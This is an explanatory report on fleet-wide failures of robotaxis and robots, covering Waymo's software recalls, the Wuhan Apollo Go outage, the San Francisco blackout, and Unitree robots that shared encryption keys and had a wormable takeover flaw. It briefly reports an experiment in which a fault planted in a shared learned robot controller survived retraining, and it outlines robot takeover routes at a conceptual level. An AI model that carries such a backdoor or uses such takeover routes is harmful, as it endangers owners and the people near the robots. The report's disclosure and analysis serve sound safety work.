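On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, even for testing. It called them an "imminent hazard" because they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that, according to the DMV, the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action over incidents in May. The ban will remain until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

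Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips everywhere. Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* reports that Waymo had been using freeways in five of its 13 areas. On 19 November, Waymo filed recall 26E086, which covers 4,488 vehicles with its fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems. At the end of the month, the company was still working on a remedy, and keeping the vehicles off freeways was the only protection.

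The published accounts of this recall don't give a technical cause. The June repair may have failed, or the cars may have encountered kinds of closure it didn't cover. A line of cones and a weaving patrol car both mean a lane is closed, but software trained to recognise one may not recognise the other.

### The school-bus repair

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars often slowed or stopped for such a bus and then drove on too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to an update.

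The cars already had a long-standing feature that keeps them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. It caused no such trouble until a software release, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. With the new predictions, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and move the car off to let the bus through. A change to one part of the program had made another part dangerous, much as in the 192 medical-device recalls that the FDA blamed on later changes to software.

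Waymo's engineers found the behaviour in October, after noticing that the cars were passing school buses more often. On 30 October the company decided to send out a correction before the next regular release, and it installed the update gradually between 5 and 17 November. A gradual rollout can let engineers catch a bad update before it reaches every car, but it also leaves some cars driving with the old fault for longer. The last of the 12 citations that Waymo linked to the fault dates from 14 November, three days before the rollout ended. Waymo filed the recall, for 3,067 systems, on 10 December.

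However, the fault in the report can't explain everything the schools had seen. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses* reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, had issued its 20th citation by 1 December, so at least eight were not among Waymo's 12. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports six more cases in Atlanta since May. Any that happened before the new release must have had another cause. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* mentions at least five violations in Austin after Waymo had supposedly solved the problem, though some may have happened during the rollout.

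Cars with the corrected software could still pass a stopped school bus, as happened in Austin on 12 January 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus picking up children. The car then queried a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

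The recalled fault may have played no part in this. The car had stopped and requested help, and it moved because an assistant gave it a wrong answer. To prevent a repeat, Waymo would have to train its assistants better or program the car to stay put whenever its sensor data conflicts with their answer.

NHTSA opened a recall query on 6 November 2026 because most of the school-bus incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished the repair. Investigators want to know whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Waymo may well have removed the fault it described without solving the problem that worried the schools, because a recall report defines a defect by its mechanism and at least one other mechanism led to the same result.

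### Floods and police hand signals

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected the water and slowed down but drove in, and the flood swept it away. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo changed its maps and weather rules the same day so that its cars would avoid fast roads at risk of flooding. This was a temporary fix, and in a letter to Waymo, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA required an amended report describing the actual remedy. The temporary fix apparently wasn't enough, because CBS News reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May after its cars had been entering flooded streets.

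The other case began on 8 May 2026 at a junction where police were directing traffic by hand. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* says that a Waymo stopped when an officer told it to. Passing traffic then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward and collided with another vehicle. Waymo began sending out a correction in mid-September, finished on 6 November and filed the recall on 19 November.

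| Recall | Fault | Systems or vehicles | First known incident | Defect report | Repair complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25E084 | Passes stopped school buses | 3,067 | 22 September 2025 | 10 December 2025 | 17 November 2025 |
| 26E026 | Enters flooded fast roads | 3,791 | 20 April 2026 | 1 May 2026 | Restriction only when filed |
| 26E035 | Enters freeway construction zones | 3,871 | 11 April 2026 | 12 June 2026 | 29 June 2026 |
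| 26E086 | Enters closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | October 2026 | 19 November 2026 | None by 30 November 2026 |
| 26E087 | Forgets police hand signals | 4,488 | 8 May 2026 | 19 November 2026 | 6 November 2026 |

In two of the five cases, Waymo had repaired every car before it filed the recall, and the hand-signal report came more than six months after the crash. In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, Koopman asks why the company didn't treat its quick fixes as recalls from the start, since it later acknowledged that the faults were safety defects. He also wonders how many other quick fixes the public never hears about.

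A robotaxi company changes its software constantly, and NHTSA would learn little from a defect report on every adjustment. EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* reports that Waymo favours more discussion of how recall procedures should apply to software that changes over time. But in the school-bus and freeway cases, with a prompt report, NHTSA would have known about the first fix in time to ask how Waymo had tested it.

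### How many clean days show that a repair worked

Suppose Waymo installs a remedy for the closed-lane fault and sends its cars back onto the freeways. There were 11 entries in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November, a rate of 11/40 = 0.275 a day. If entries are independent, the 3/*n* rule applies to days as well as miles, so 3/0.275 ≈ 11 days without an entry would show, with 95% confidence, that the repair had lowered the rate. Showing that it had cut the rate to a tenth would take about 110 such days. Both figures hold only if as many cars drive as far past as many closures each day as in the autumn.

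This calculation assumes the old rate is known exactly, but that rate is based on only 11 events. If the repair changed nothing, each entry was equally likely to fall on any day in the combined period of 40 + *t* days, and the chance that all 11 fell in the first 40 days is [40/(40 + *t*)]¹¹. This chance falls to 5% when *t* is about 13 days. The same correction raises the time needed to show a tenfold improvement to 125 days.

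Clustering matters much more. The 13 entries in the spring occurred on only three days, in groups of one, five and seven, presumably because several cars came to the same closure one after another. In the autumn, three cars entered one construction zone on 5 November and there were three entries on 9 November. If each of those groups had a single cause, the 11 entries amount to at most seven separate episodes:

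| How the 11 entries arose | Clean days to show any improvement | Clean days to show a tenfold improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 11 independent events, old rate known | 11 | 110 |
| 11 independent events, old rate uncertain | 13 | 125 |
| 7 episodes, old rate known | 17 | 170 |
| 3 episodes, as in the spring, old rate known | 40 | 400 |

Even the last row may be too optimistic. The accounts of Waymo's November filing mention no closed-lane entries between the return of public freeway rides on 30 July and the end of September. If there were none, the cars went 63 days without an entry after the June repair. Had the repair done nothing, and had episodes continued at the spring's rate of three in 38 days, the chance of that would have been less than 1%. An engineer could reasonably have declared success in September, but there were 11 entries in the next 40 days.

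By then Waymo had more cars, and they may have been driving more freeway miles at night, when crews close lanes. A later release may also have undone part of the repair, as the August 2025 release had disturbed the cars' behaviour around school buses. Counting entries per closure encountered, instead of per day, would remove the effect of a larger fleet or a busier season for roadworks, but not the effect of a new release, which needs a separate test.

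The same arithmetic gives a more encouraging result for the school buses. In autumn 2025 Waymo's cars were committing about 1.5 violations a week in Austin. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports Waymo's statement that it has received no citations since March 2026. At the old rate, the roughly 20 school weeks from then to early November would have produced about 30 violations. By the 3/*n* rule, the rate is now below 3/20 = 0.15 a week, less than a tenth of the old rate, provided that the buses' cameras and the police still catch most violations. But most of the known incidents came after the November 2025 update, so the improvement is probably due in large part to something Waymo changed later.

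Engineers can also replay the 13 spring incidents in a simulator or put cones on a test track, but a program adjusted to pass those 13 cases may still fail in a new one. To show with 95% confidence that a car enters fewer than one in 1,000 closures, they would need to test it without a failure on about 3,000 different closures, chosen to resemble real ones. Koopman argued in June that the freeway failure cast doubt on how Waymo validates its quick fixes. He also asked whether repairs are harder with *end-to-end* machine learning, in which one network handles everything from sensor data to driving decisions. Waymo's reports neither confirm this nor rule it out.

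In California, Waymo can collect new freeway evidence only with a specialist behind the wheel, who can take over before the car reaches the workers. If these supervised cars cover a tenth of the earlier freeway mileage, collecting the evidence would take 110 days instead of 11, or three years instead of 110 days. The DMV has not said it wants this kind of statistical proof, and it would probably have to accept test-track results as well.

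### Tesla's and Cruise's recalls

A repair is even harder to judge when it has to change how people behave, as with Tesla's Autopilot. Autopilot steers and controls the speed, but the driver must stay ready to take over. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars in the United States because the system did too little to keep drivers attentive. The remedy was an over-the-air update with more prominent warnings and stricter checks. NHTSA opened a recall query in April 2024, after updated cars had crashed and its own preliminary tests had raised doubts about the remedy. Part of the remedy also worked only if the owner switched it on, and the driver could easily switch it off.

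Waymo controls every car in its fleet and can install whatever software it likes, so it doesn't have this problem. Its school-bus repair still led to the same kind of query, so full control of the fleet makes a repair faster but no more likely to work.

Cruise's cars had a far rarer fault. After one of them dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023, Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed how they behave after a collision. The company estimated that without the change, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that the repair had helped at all would have taken 30 million to 300 million miles without such a crash, several times what Cruise's driverless cars had ever driven. The evidence for the repair could come only from staged tests and analysis, and anyone relying on it had to trust Cruise to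 report the results honestly.

Cruise had a software update ready within weeks of the crash, but by then it had lost that trust. California's DMV suspended its driverless permits on 24 October 2023, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise's first report to NHTSA had also left out that the car dragged the pedestrian. The company stopped driverless service everywhere within days of the suspension and never resumed it for passengers. In December 2024 its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business.

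### Restricting one function

The DMV barred Waymo from freeways but let it keep driving on city streets, whereas it had stopped Cruise's whole driverless service. The difference makes sense because Waymo's fault was tied to one type of road, which its cars can leave out of their routes at once. Cruise had no single function to switch off, since a car can hit a pedestrian on any street.

The main argument for a partial restriction is that people will drive if the robotaxis don't. On Waymo's own figures, human drivers covering the fleet's 4 million weekly miles would have about 12 more injury crashes a week than the robotaxis do. The true number would be lower, since the cars drive some of those miles empty and some passengers would stay at home or take a train. The higher speeds on freeways are also a reason to keep the cars off them in particular. A car at 65 mph has nearly seven times the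 kinetic energy of one at 25 mph, and it can't safely stop in its lane to wait for help.

Waymo defends its record mainly with its crash statistics, including 95% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. These are good reasons not to stop the whole fleet, but a much weaker defence of freeway driving, because Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways. The company also points out that nobody was hurt in the closed-lane incidents. But a clean record over only 11 entries is compatible with a collision in up to 24% of entries, which would mean two dozen collisions a year at the autumn's rate of about 100 entries a year. In Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, Waymo calls the two November recalls "standard steps" in improving its technology as it expands into more complex driving. That is a fair description of a first recall, but less fair of a second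 within six months for much the same behaviour.

A partial restriction protects people only if the fault is confined to the restricted function. City streets have construction zones and police officers too, and the hand-signal crash happened at an ordinary junction. Scripps News mentions a CNN analysis from June that found hundreds of reports of dangerous driving by robotaxis, including cases in which the cars ignored emergency road closures or drove into crime scenes. Waymo replied that these were largely isolated incidents. If the cars have a general difficulty with temporary instructions, the freeway ban removes the most dangerous cases but leaves the less dangerous ones on city streets.

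Waymo could also have used a narrow restriction to address the school-bus fault. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) reports that the Austin school district asked Waymo to stay off the roads from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Tanya Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it had done so or planned to. The car that passed a school bus on 12 January, on a remote assistant's advice, was driving through Austin at 7:55 a.m., within the hours the district had asked Waymo to avoid.

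## A hundred robotaxis stopped at once: the Wuhan outage

Waymo's recalls were for mistakes in software that every car carried. A fleet can also fail because of something outside the cars. On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese internet company Baidu, stopped in traffic in Wuhan, some in the middle of elevated roads. Neither Baidu nor the government has published the cause. The most likely explanation is that the cars all lost contact with the same remote computers, so each car may have been in working order.

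### The evening of 31 March

Wuhan's police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. that Apollo Go cars were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). TechNode (2026) describes cars stopped in fast lanes and in the middle of elevated roads with their hazard lights flashing. A traffic officer gave the figure of at least 100 in a video cited in The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* puts the Wuhan fleet at more than 1,000, so the officer's count may have been low, or many cars may have been parked or unaffected.

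One passenger, Lu Guanggu, was on the elevated Third Ring Road when his car stopped. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) reports that his 20-minute trip took nearly two hours, and that after half an hour he received an automated message citing a "network issue". The doors opened, but he stayed inside because of the traffic. In City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*, Lu says that lorries sped past on both sides and that his calls to the car's emergency line kept getting cut off. He eventually got through to a hotline, waited almost an hour for a promised specialist, and then called the police, who arrived with an Apollo Go driver at about 11 p.m.

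Another passenger reached an employee within seconds by pressing the emergency button, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). The screen had shown that staff would arrive in about five minutes, but nobody had come after ten. The employee blamed a network fault, offered a refund and let the passenger get out.

The police said nobody was injured. Wang mentions videos of other vehicles rear-ending stopped robotaxis, so the lack of injuries was partly luck. Swissinfo's *China vuelve a conceder permisos para 'robotaxis' tras incidente en Wuhan* says there were no accidents at all, which is hard to reconcile with those videos.

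### What Baidu and the government have disclosed

The official explanation, which the police called preliminary, is a "system failure". The phrase could refer to the driving software, Baidu's servers or the mobile network. *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), attributes the outage to a fault in the cloud system, meaning the remote servers, but doesn't say how anyone established this.

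Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University whom Wang quotes, also thinks that the link between the cars and the servers failed, because so many cars stopped at once. This is a reasonable inference, since a hundred cars on different roads are unlikely to have all met a difficult situation within the same few minutes. But a faulty update or a calendar error inside the cars could also have stopped them together. Industry insiders quoted by FintecDaily suspect that a safety self-check stopped the cars, but this doesn't explain what triggered the check.

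On 2 April, Wuhan's transport bureau promised to publish its findings and the corrective measures. By late July, neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed details of the cause, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). In September, FintecDaily reported that Baidu still hadn't explained the cause or what it had changed. By contrast, Airbus named the suspect software version within a month of the JetBlue upset, and airlines could look up which aircraft had it. Apollo Go operates in 28 cities, and the public can't tell which ones have the weakness that stopped the cars in Wuhan.

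### Why a working car stops

A robotaxi steers and brakes with its own computer, but it usually relies on its operator's servers for trips and on remote staff for help in confusing situations. If the connection fails, the staff can't see what the car is doing or help it. *Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) lists nearly 30 reasons for an automated car to bring itself to a safe stop, including a long interruption of the radio link. Most of the other reasons, such as a broken sensor or a patch of fog, affect one car or a few. Losing a shared server is a common-cause failure, which affects every car that depends on the server even if none of the cars is faulty.

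Engineers call the result of such a stop a *minimal risk condition*. Kröger and Brettin point out that this is the state with the least risk in the current situation, which isn't necessarily a safe one. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) cites a warning that braking to a halt without changing course is often not low-risk. A car that stops in its lane because it has lost its connection also does so regardless of whether the cars around it are doing the same.

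Getting the cars moving again can require a person for each one. Under EU rules, a fully automated car may leave its safe stop only after its own checks or a human operator confirm that the cause is gone. A 2024 international standard always requires human involvement. That is a sensible precaution for a single car, but if 100 cars stop, people have to confirm 100 restarts, even if the servers were down for only a minute. Baidu hasn't said what its cars needed before they could drive on.

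### Why recovery crews fall behind

Suppose an operator has five recovery crews, and each takes 30 minutes to reach a stopped car and move it. One stopped car blocks its lane for half an hour. If 100 cars stop together, the crews need 20 rounds. The last cars wait ten hours and the average car waits more than five. Together they block lanes for 525 hours, so 100 times as many stopped cars cause 1,050 times as much obstruction. For *N* cars, *c* crews and *s* hours per car, the total is roughly

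*N*²*s*/(2*c*)

when there are many more cars than crews. Doubling the number of stopped cars quadruples the obstruction.

The danger grows in the same way. If a stopped car has a 1% chance of being hit in each half hour, a single breakdown has a 1% chance of causing a collision, but 100 simultaneous breakdowns would cause about ten. Real crews would be slower still, because the stopped cars block the roads they need. A company can't reasonably keep 100 crews waiting for an event that may happen once every several years, so it has to reduce the number of cars that need a crew.

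Traffic can usually get around one stopped car, but two side by side may close the road. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) mentions about ten robotaxis that stopped together in San Francisco's North Beach district in 2023 and blocked access because the streets there are narrow.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote assistant a request to confirm that it's safe to go, and wait for the answer. Waymo (2026) told California's Public Utilities Commission that the first lights failed at about noon and that its cars performed well until about 5 p.m., when requests rose far above normal and answers slowed. Waymo suspended the service at 5:55 p.m. and resumed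 it in most areas the next day.

Waymo recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the county transportation authority (SFCTA, 2026) both describe these as more than 1,500 robotaxis, but only 829 Waymo cars were in the area, so many must have stopped more than once. Some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. In over 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself.

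Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that the company had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. According to KQED, Waymo has 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars. If each of 7,000 crossings had taken an operator a minute, 70 operators could have handled them all in 100 minutes, so the total workload probably wasn't the problem. The requests may have come in a short burst, or taken much longer than a minute each, or many operators may have been busy with other cities.

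Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suggests that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could also make delays keep growing. He noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so operators might have needed to free particular cars first, an order they could miss by treating each request separately. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure".

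The city's emergency services had trouble reaching the company too. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, and one spent 53 minutes on hold. SFCTA reports that stopped Waymos delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that caused the power cut.

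| | San Francisco | Wuhan |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Power cut and dark traffic lights | Undisclosed "system failure" |
| Scale | 1,593 stops among 829 cars | At least 100 cars |
| Could the cars drive on? | Yes, after a delay, in over 96% of stops | Apparently not without help |
| Service suspended | Until the next day in most areas | About four months |
| Explanation | Published by the company | None published |

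Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. Waymo can also mark a whole region as having a blackout, so that cars there make fewer requests. This directly addresses the cause and takes much less staff time than answering each car. But every car in the region now depends on that mark being right, so Waymo needs to test what happens if someone sets it by mistake.

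### China's pause on new permits

The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026) reports that in April 2026 three Chinese agencies, including the industry ministry, met officials from cities with robotaxis and told local governments to review robotaxi safety. China also stopped issuing new permits. This prevented companies from adding cars to their fleets, starting new trials or expanding to other cities, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*. These reports rely on unnamed sources, and Reuters could not immediately verify the pause.

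The pause also applied to Baidu's competitors. This was hard on companies whose cars had kept running, but their fleets may also depend on shared servers, and the obstruction from a mass stop grows faster than the fleet does. Freezing fleet sizes limited the damage a second outage could do while officials looked for the cause of the first.

The industry review ended in late June. By 23 July some cities were granting permits again, and one of the first went to Momenta for trials in Shenzhen. Wuhan residents had seen Apollo Go cars on the streets since early July, some with safety drivers. By early August, passengers could book rides in three districts: Hanyang, Caidian and the economic development zone. FintecDaily describes these as outlying areas with simpler traffic than the centre. It also reports that users in Caidian could place orders but waited a long time without getting a car.

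Starting with fewer cars on quieter roads makes sense even if Baidu has repaired the fault, since halving the number of cars in a mass stop would reduce the obstruction to a quarter. But no cause has been published, so outsiders have little reason to believe the repair worked, other than a few months without another mass stop. OECD's *Autonomous Vehicle Malfunction in Wuhan Prompts Chinese Road Safety Law Reform* (2026), an AI-generated summary, says the outage also led the authorities to propose new legal duties for autonomous vehicles and their makers.

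### Reaching the kerb without a connection

Zhu thinks a car that loses its connection should ideally pull over to the roadside. To do this, it needs a stored map, working sensors and a route to a stopping place, which it updates as it drives. A car whose only problem is a lost connection should have all of these. But if the Wuhan cars stopped because a self-check found a fault in their driving systems, moving them across two lanes of traffic might have been more dangerous than leaving them where they were. Engineers therefore need to know why the cars stopped before they can say whether pulling over would have worked.

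According to Wang, Lu's car eventually left the main carriageway after the emergency system responded. This suggests that the car could still move, but not that it could have done so on its own. There may also not be enough room to pull over. Tandon and colleagues report that during severe weather in Austin in 2024, several robotaxis pulled over as intended but still partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp. A hundred cars would also need the same stopping places.

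Smith wants a minimum standard for what counts as a minimal risk condition. He says a car that simply pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, arguably shouldn't qualify as "level 4", the industry's label for cars that need no human to take over. Under such a standard, a manufacturer would have to show where its cars go when the connection fails, and testers could check this on a closed road by cutting the connection.

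### Separate services and staged updates

An operator can divide its fleet among several independent sets of servers. Suppose 1,000 cars share one service that fails once a year. Splitting them among ten services that each fail once a year would produce ten outages of 100 cars instead of one of 1,000. The same number of cars would stop, but if five crews clear them, the total time that cars block the road falls from about 50,000 hours to about 5,000. This works only if the services are separate, because services that run the same program, receive the same bad data or use the same mobile network can still fail together. A second mobile network protects against the loss of the first but not against a server failure.

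There is little direct evidence for splitting robotaxi fleets. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a training run with 96 robots in which faults occurred every 22 minutes on average. After a typical fault, the fleet completed 99% as many tasks as before, and the figure never fell below 88%. These faults were local, so the result shows that a fleet can keep working when its machines don't have to wait for each other, but not that it would survive losing a shared server.

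*Staged updates* limit the damage from new software. An operator installs a new version in a few cars, watches them, and then extends it to larger groups. Suppose an update gives each car in a fleet of 1,000 a 1% chance per day of stopping in traffic. If ten cars ran the update first, the chance that at least one would stop on the first day would be only about 10%. If 100 cars then ran it for three days, that chance would rise to 95%, and about three cars would stop. If all 1,000 cars got the update at once, about ten would stop every day.

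A staged rollout can't catch a fault that appears only on a certain date or when the whole fleet connects at once. The operator also has to stage server changes, by connecting a small part of the fleet to the new version first. No published account blames an update for the Wuhan outage, so the case for staging rests on other failures, such as the Waymo release that disrupted its cars' behaviour around school buses.

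### Drills for a mass failure

In Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), Koopman proposes that Waymo hold mock disaster drills at its test sites and invite city officials. Smith and his colleague Matt Wansley have called for emergency plans that cover what happens when communications fail or when assistants and recovery crews are overwhelmed. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, calls in Insurance Journal (2025) for federal rules that require backup remote operations.

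The evidence for drills is indirect but fairly strong. In both cities, the robotaxi company's help lines failed along with its cars, and a drill could have revealed this weakness without stopping any cars in traffic. A company could simulate several hundred requests at once and measure how long the last caller waits. In California, it could compare the result with a legal standard, because a law in force from July 2026 requires robotaxi companies to let first responders reach a human operator within 30 seconds. A company that answers in ten seconds on an ordinary day may still miss that limit during a blackout. At the March hearing, Waymo could not say how many extra staff it had hired to handle such surges.

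## One flaw in every robot: the Unitree vulnerability and shared robot models

The robotaxis in Wuhan probably stopped together because they shared a server. Robots can also share a secret key, so an attacker who extracts it from one robot can use it on the others. Four robot models from the Chinese company Unitree all stored the same keys, and in September 2025 security researchers disclosed a flaw that let anyone with a Bluetooth radio take complete control of them. Robots from different manufacturers are also starting to share learned controllers. In one experiment, researchers planted a fault in such a controller and trained it further on clean data, and the fault still worked in about 80% of real-world trials.

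### Four models with the same keys

Unitree's robots are cheap enough for universities and hobbyists. Humanoid Guide's *Unitree exhibits G1 at IFA amid unresolved security questions* (2026) puts the base price of the G1, a small humanoid, at about $13,500. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reports that Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published the flaw on 20 September 2025. It affected the G1 and H1 humanoids and the four-legged Go2 and B2. The magazine knew of no earlier major public exploit of a commercial humanoid.

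The weak point was the Bluetooth connection that an owner uses to set up the robot's Wi-Fi. The robots encrypted this connection with keys that Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, describe as "shared across all units". *Beyond Model Jailbreak* (2025) found the same on the Go2, where no part of the check depended on a secret unique to the individual robot. Anyone with the keys could therefore pass as the owner of any robot. A separate fault in the setup software then gave that person full control of the robot's computer.

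The four models have different bodies and are separate classes, but their fault has the same source. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's cybersecurity agency, states that all Unitree models use firmware (the robot's built-in software) derived from one codebase, with one main branch for humanoids and one for four-legged robots. An investigator who found the flaw in a G1 and checked only other G1s would have missed the other three models.

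Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues call the G1's security architecture the most mature they have seen in a commercial robot. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey of six major platforms, is more critical and describes serious flaws that affect Unitree's entire fleet. Both assessments can be true, because good encryption elsewhere in the robot doesn't help if every unit accepts the same key for access.

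### What one stolen key opens

Suppose an expert needs 200 hours to extract the key from the first robot and, with practice, ten hours for each one after that. If a manufacturer has sold 10,000 robots with the same key, those 200 hours give the expert access to all of them. If each robot has its own key, extracting them all takes about 100,000 hours, and the expert also has to get hold of every robot.

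Shared keys are hard to keep secret, since anyone can buy a robot and take it apart. They are also hard to replace. A manufacturer can cancel one robot's stolen key without disturbing the others, but if it cancels a shared key, every owner has to install a new one before their robot will accept commands again.

Makris and Finisterre called the flaw *wormable*, meaning that an infected robot could infect others without human help. A program on one robot could search for other Unitree robots within Bluetooth range and take them over in the same way. Humanoid Guide gives the range as about 30 metres, but an infected robot could walk to others farther away. AHA!'s *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an advisory from a group of security researchers in Austin, Texas, describes an attacker who takes control of a robot at a hostage scene or a bomb disposal and walks it towards other robots.

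How far such an infection would travel depends on the average number of further robots, *R*, that each infected robot infects before somebody cleans it. If *R* is below 1, one infected robot leads to an average total of

1 + *R* + *R*² + … = 1/(1 − *R*)

infections, which is two for *R* = 0.5 and ten for *R* = 0.9. If *R* is above 1, the infection can keep growing until it runs out of robots within reach. Repairing a fraction *p* of the robots reduces *R* to (1 − *p*)*R*, so if *R* is 4, more than 75% of them need the repair before large outbreaks become impossible.

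A single robot in a house has an *R* near 0. In a laboratory with ten robots, the first could infect the other nine, though the outbreak would probably end there unless somebody took a robot to another building. Laboratories matter because 74% of Unitree's humanoid sales in 2025 went to universities, research institutions and individual developers, according to Humanoid Guide's summary of a Tech Times report. TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* notes that spread would depend on how owners configure and update their robots. The published accounts describe no outbreak among customers' robots.

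An infection would also make the repair harder. Makris warned that an attacker could stop a robot from installing new firmware without its owner noticing. An over-the-air update would then correct the design fault in the healthy robots but might fail on the infected ones. The infection would be a unit fault in each of those robots, and someone would have to remove it by hand.

### Unitree's response

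The researchers first wrote to Unitree on 14 May 2025. According to AHA!, the company said on 20 July that a fix might take years. Unitree stopped replying that month, and the researchers decided to publish. Makris had also tried to warn the police in Nottinghamshire, England, who were testing a Go2. He said they ignored him.

On 29 September, nine days after publication, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out soon. AHA! checked the recent updates on 7 October and found that they did not remove the flaw. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the robot security company Alias Robotics, advised owners to switch off Bluetooth and connect their robots only to isolated Wi-Fi networks until a repair arrived. He added that owners have to hack the robot to secure it properly, which is impractical for most people.

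Publishing the flaw before a fix existed put owners at some risk, because attackers could learn where to look. But the company had known about the flaw for four months and had suggested that a fix might take years, and owners couldn't protect themselves from a flaw they hadn't heard of. Within days, publication had at least led the company to promise repairs publicly.

### A separate key for each robot

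The direct remedy is to give each robot its own key. The manufacturer can generate a random key for each unit, store it in that robot and give it to the owner, perhaps on a card in the box. Someone who extracts a key can then open only that robot, and an infected robot no longer has the key it would need to infect its neighbour. A manufacturer that doesn't want to store thousands of keys can calculate each one from the serial number and a master key. The master key must never be stored in the robots, or they would all share a secret again.

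However, someone still has to control who receives the keys. In August 2026 the researcher Olivier Laflamme disclosed two new ways to take over the G1 EDU, a version of the G1 for developers. Each robot had its own key, but according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026), Unitree's cloud service supplied that key to anyone with a valid Unitree account, without checking that the account owned the robot. Laflamme showed that the attack could spread from one robot to another, though he tested this only on two robots in one room.

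Shark's robot vacuum cleaners had a similar problem. Each vacuum had its own digital certificate, but its permissions were too broad, so a certificate from one vacuum could be used to send commands to others in the same cloud region. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that the researcher who found the flaw saw responses linked to the command feature from about 674,000 serial numbers in one region. He took over only one other vacuum, which he also owned. The manufacturer corrected the permissions on its servers, so owners did not have to install anything.

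Attackers can exploit a flaw in a cloud service from much further away than a flaw in Bluetooth. In *Skynet Starter Kit*, a 2025 conference talk, Qu, Xu and Xiao reported a flaw in Unitree's cloud service that let them take over any G1 connected to the internet.

Software updates need a different remedy, because the manufacturer wants to send the same file to every robot. NIST's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a weakness in how Unitree encrypts its updates. An attacker can obtain the key material and use it to alter an update that a robot would still trust. As of February 2026, the weakness appeared to affect all Unitree products, but nobody had publicly shown how to get an altered update into a robot without its owner's knowledge.

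A *digital signature* solves this problem with two keys. The manufacturer signs each update with a private key, and the robots check the signature with a public key. The public key can't create signatures, so every robot can safely store the same one. If the private key were stolen, the whole fleet would still be at risk, but the manufacturer can keep it locked away because the robots don't need a copy.

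### Are the robots repaired?

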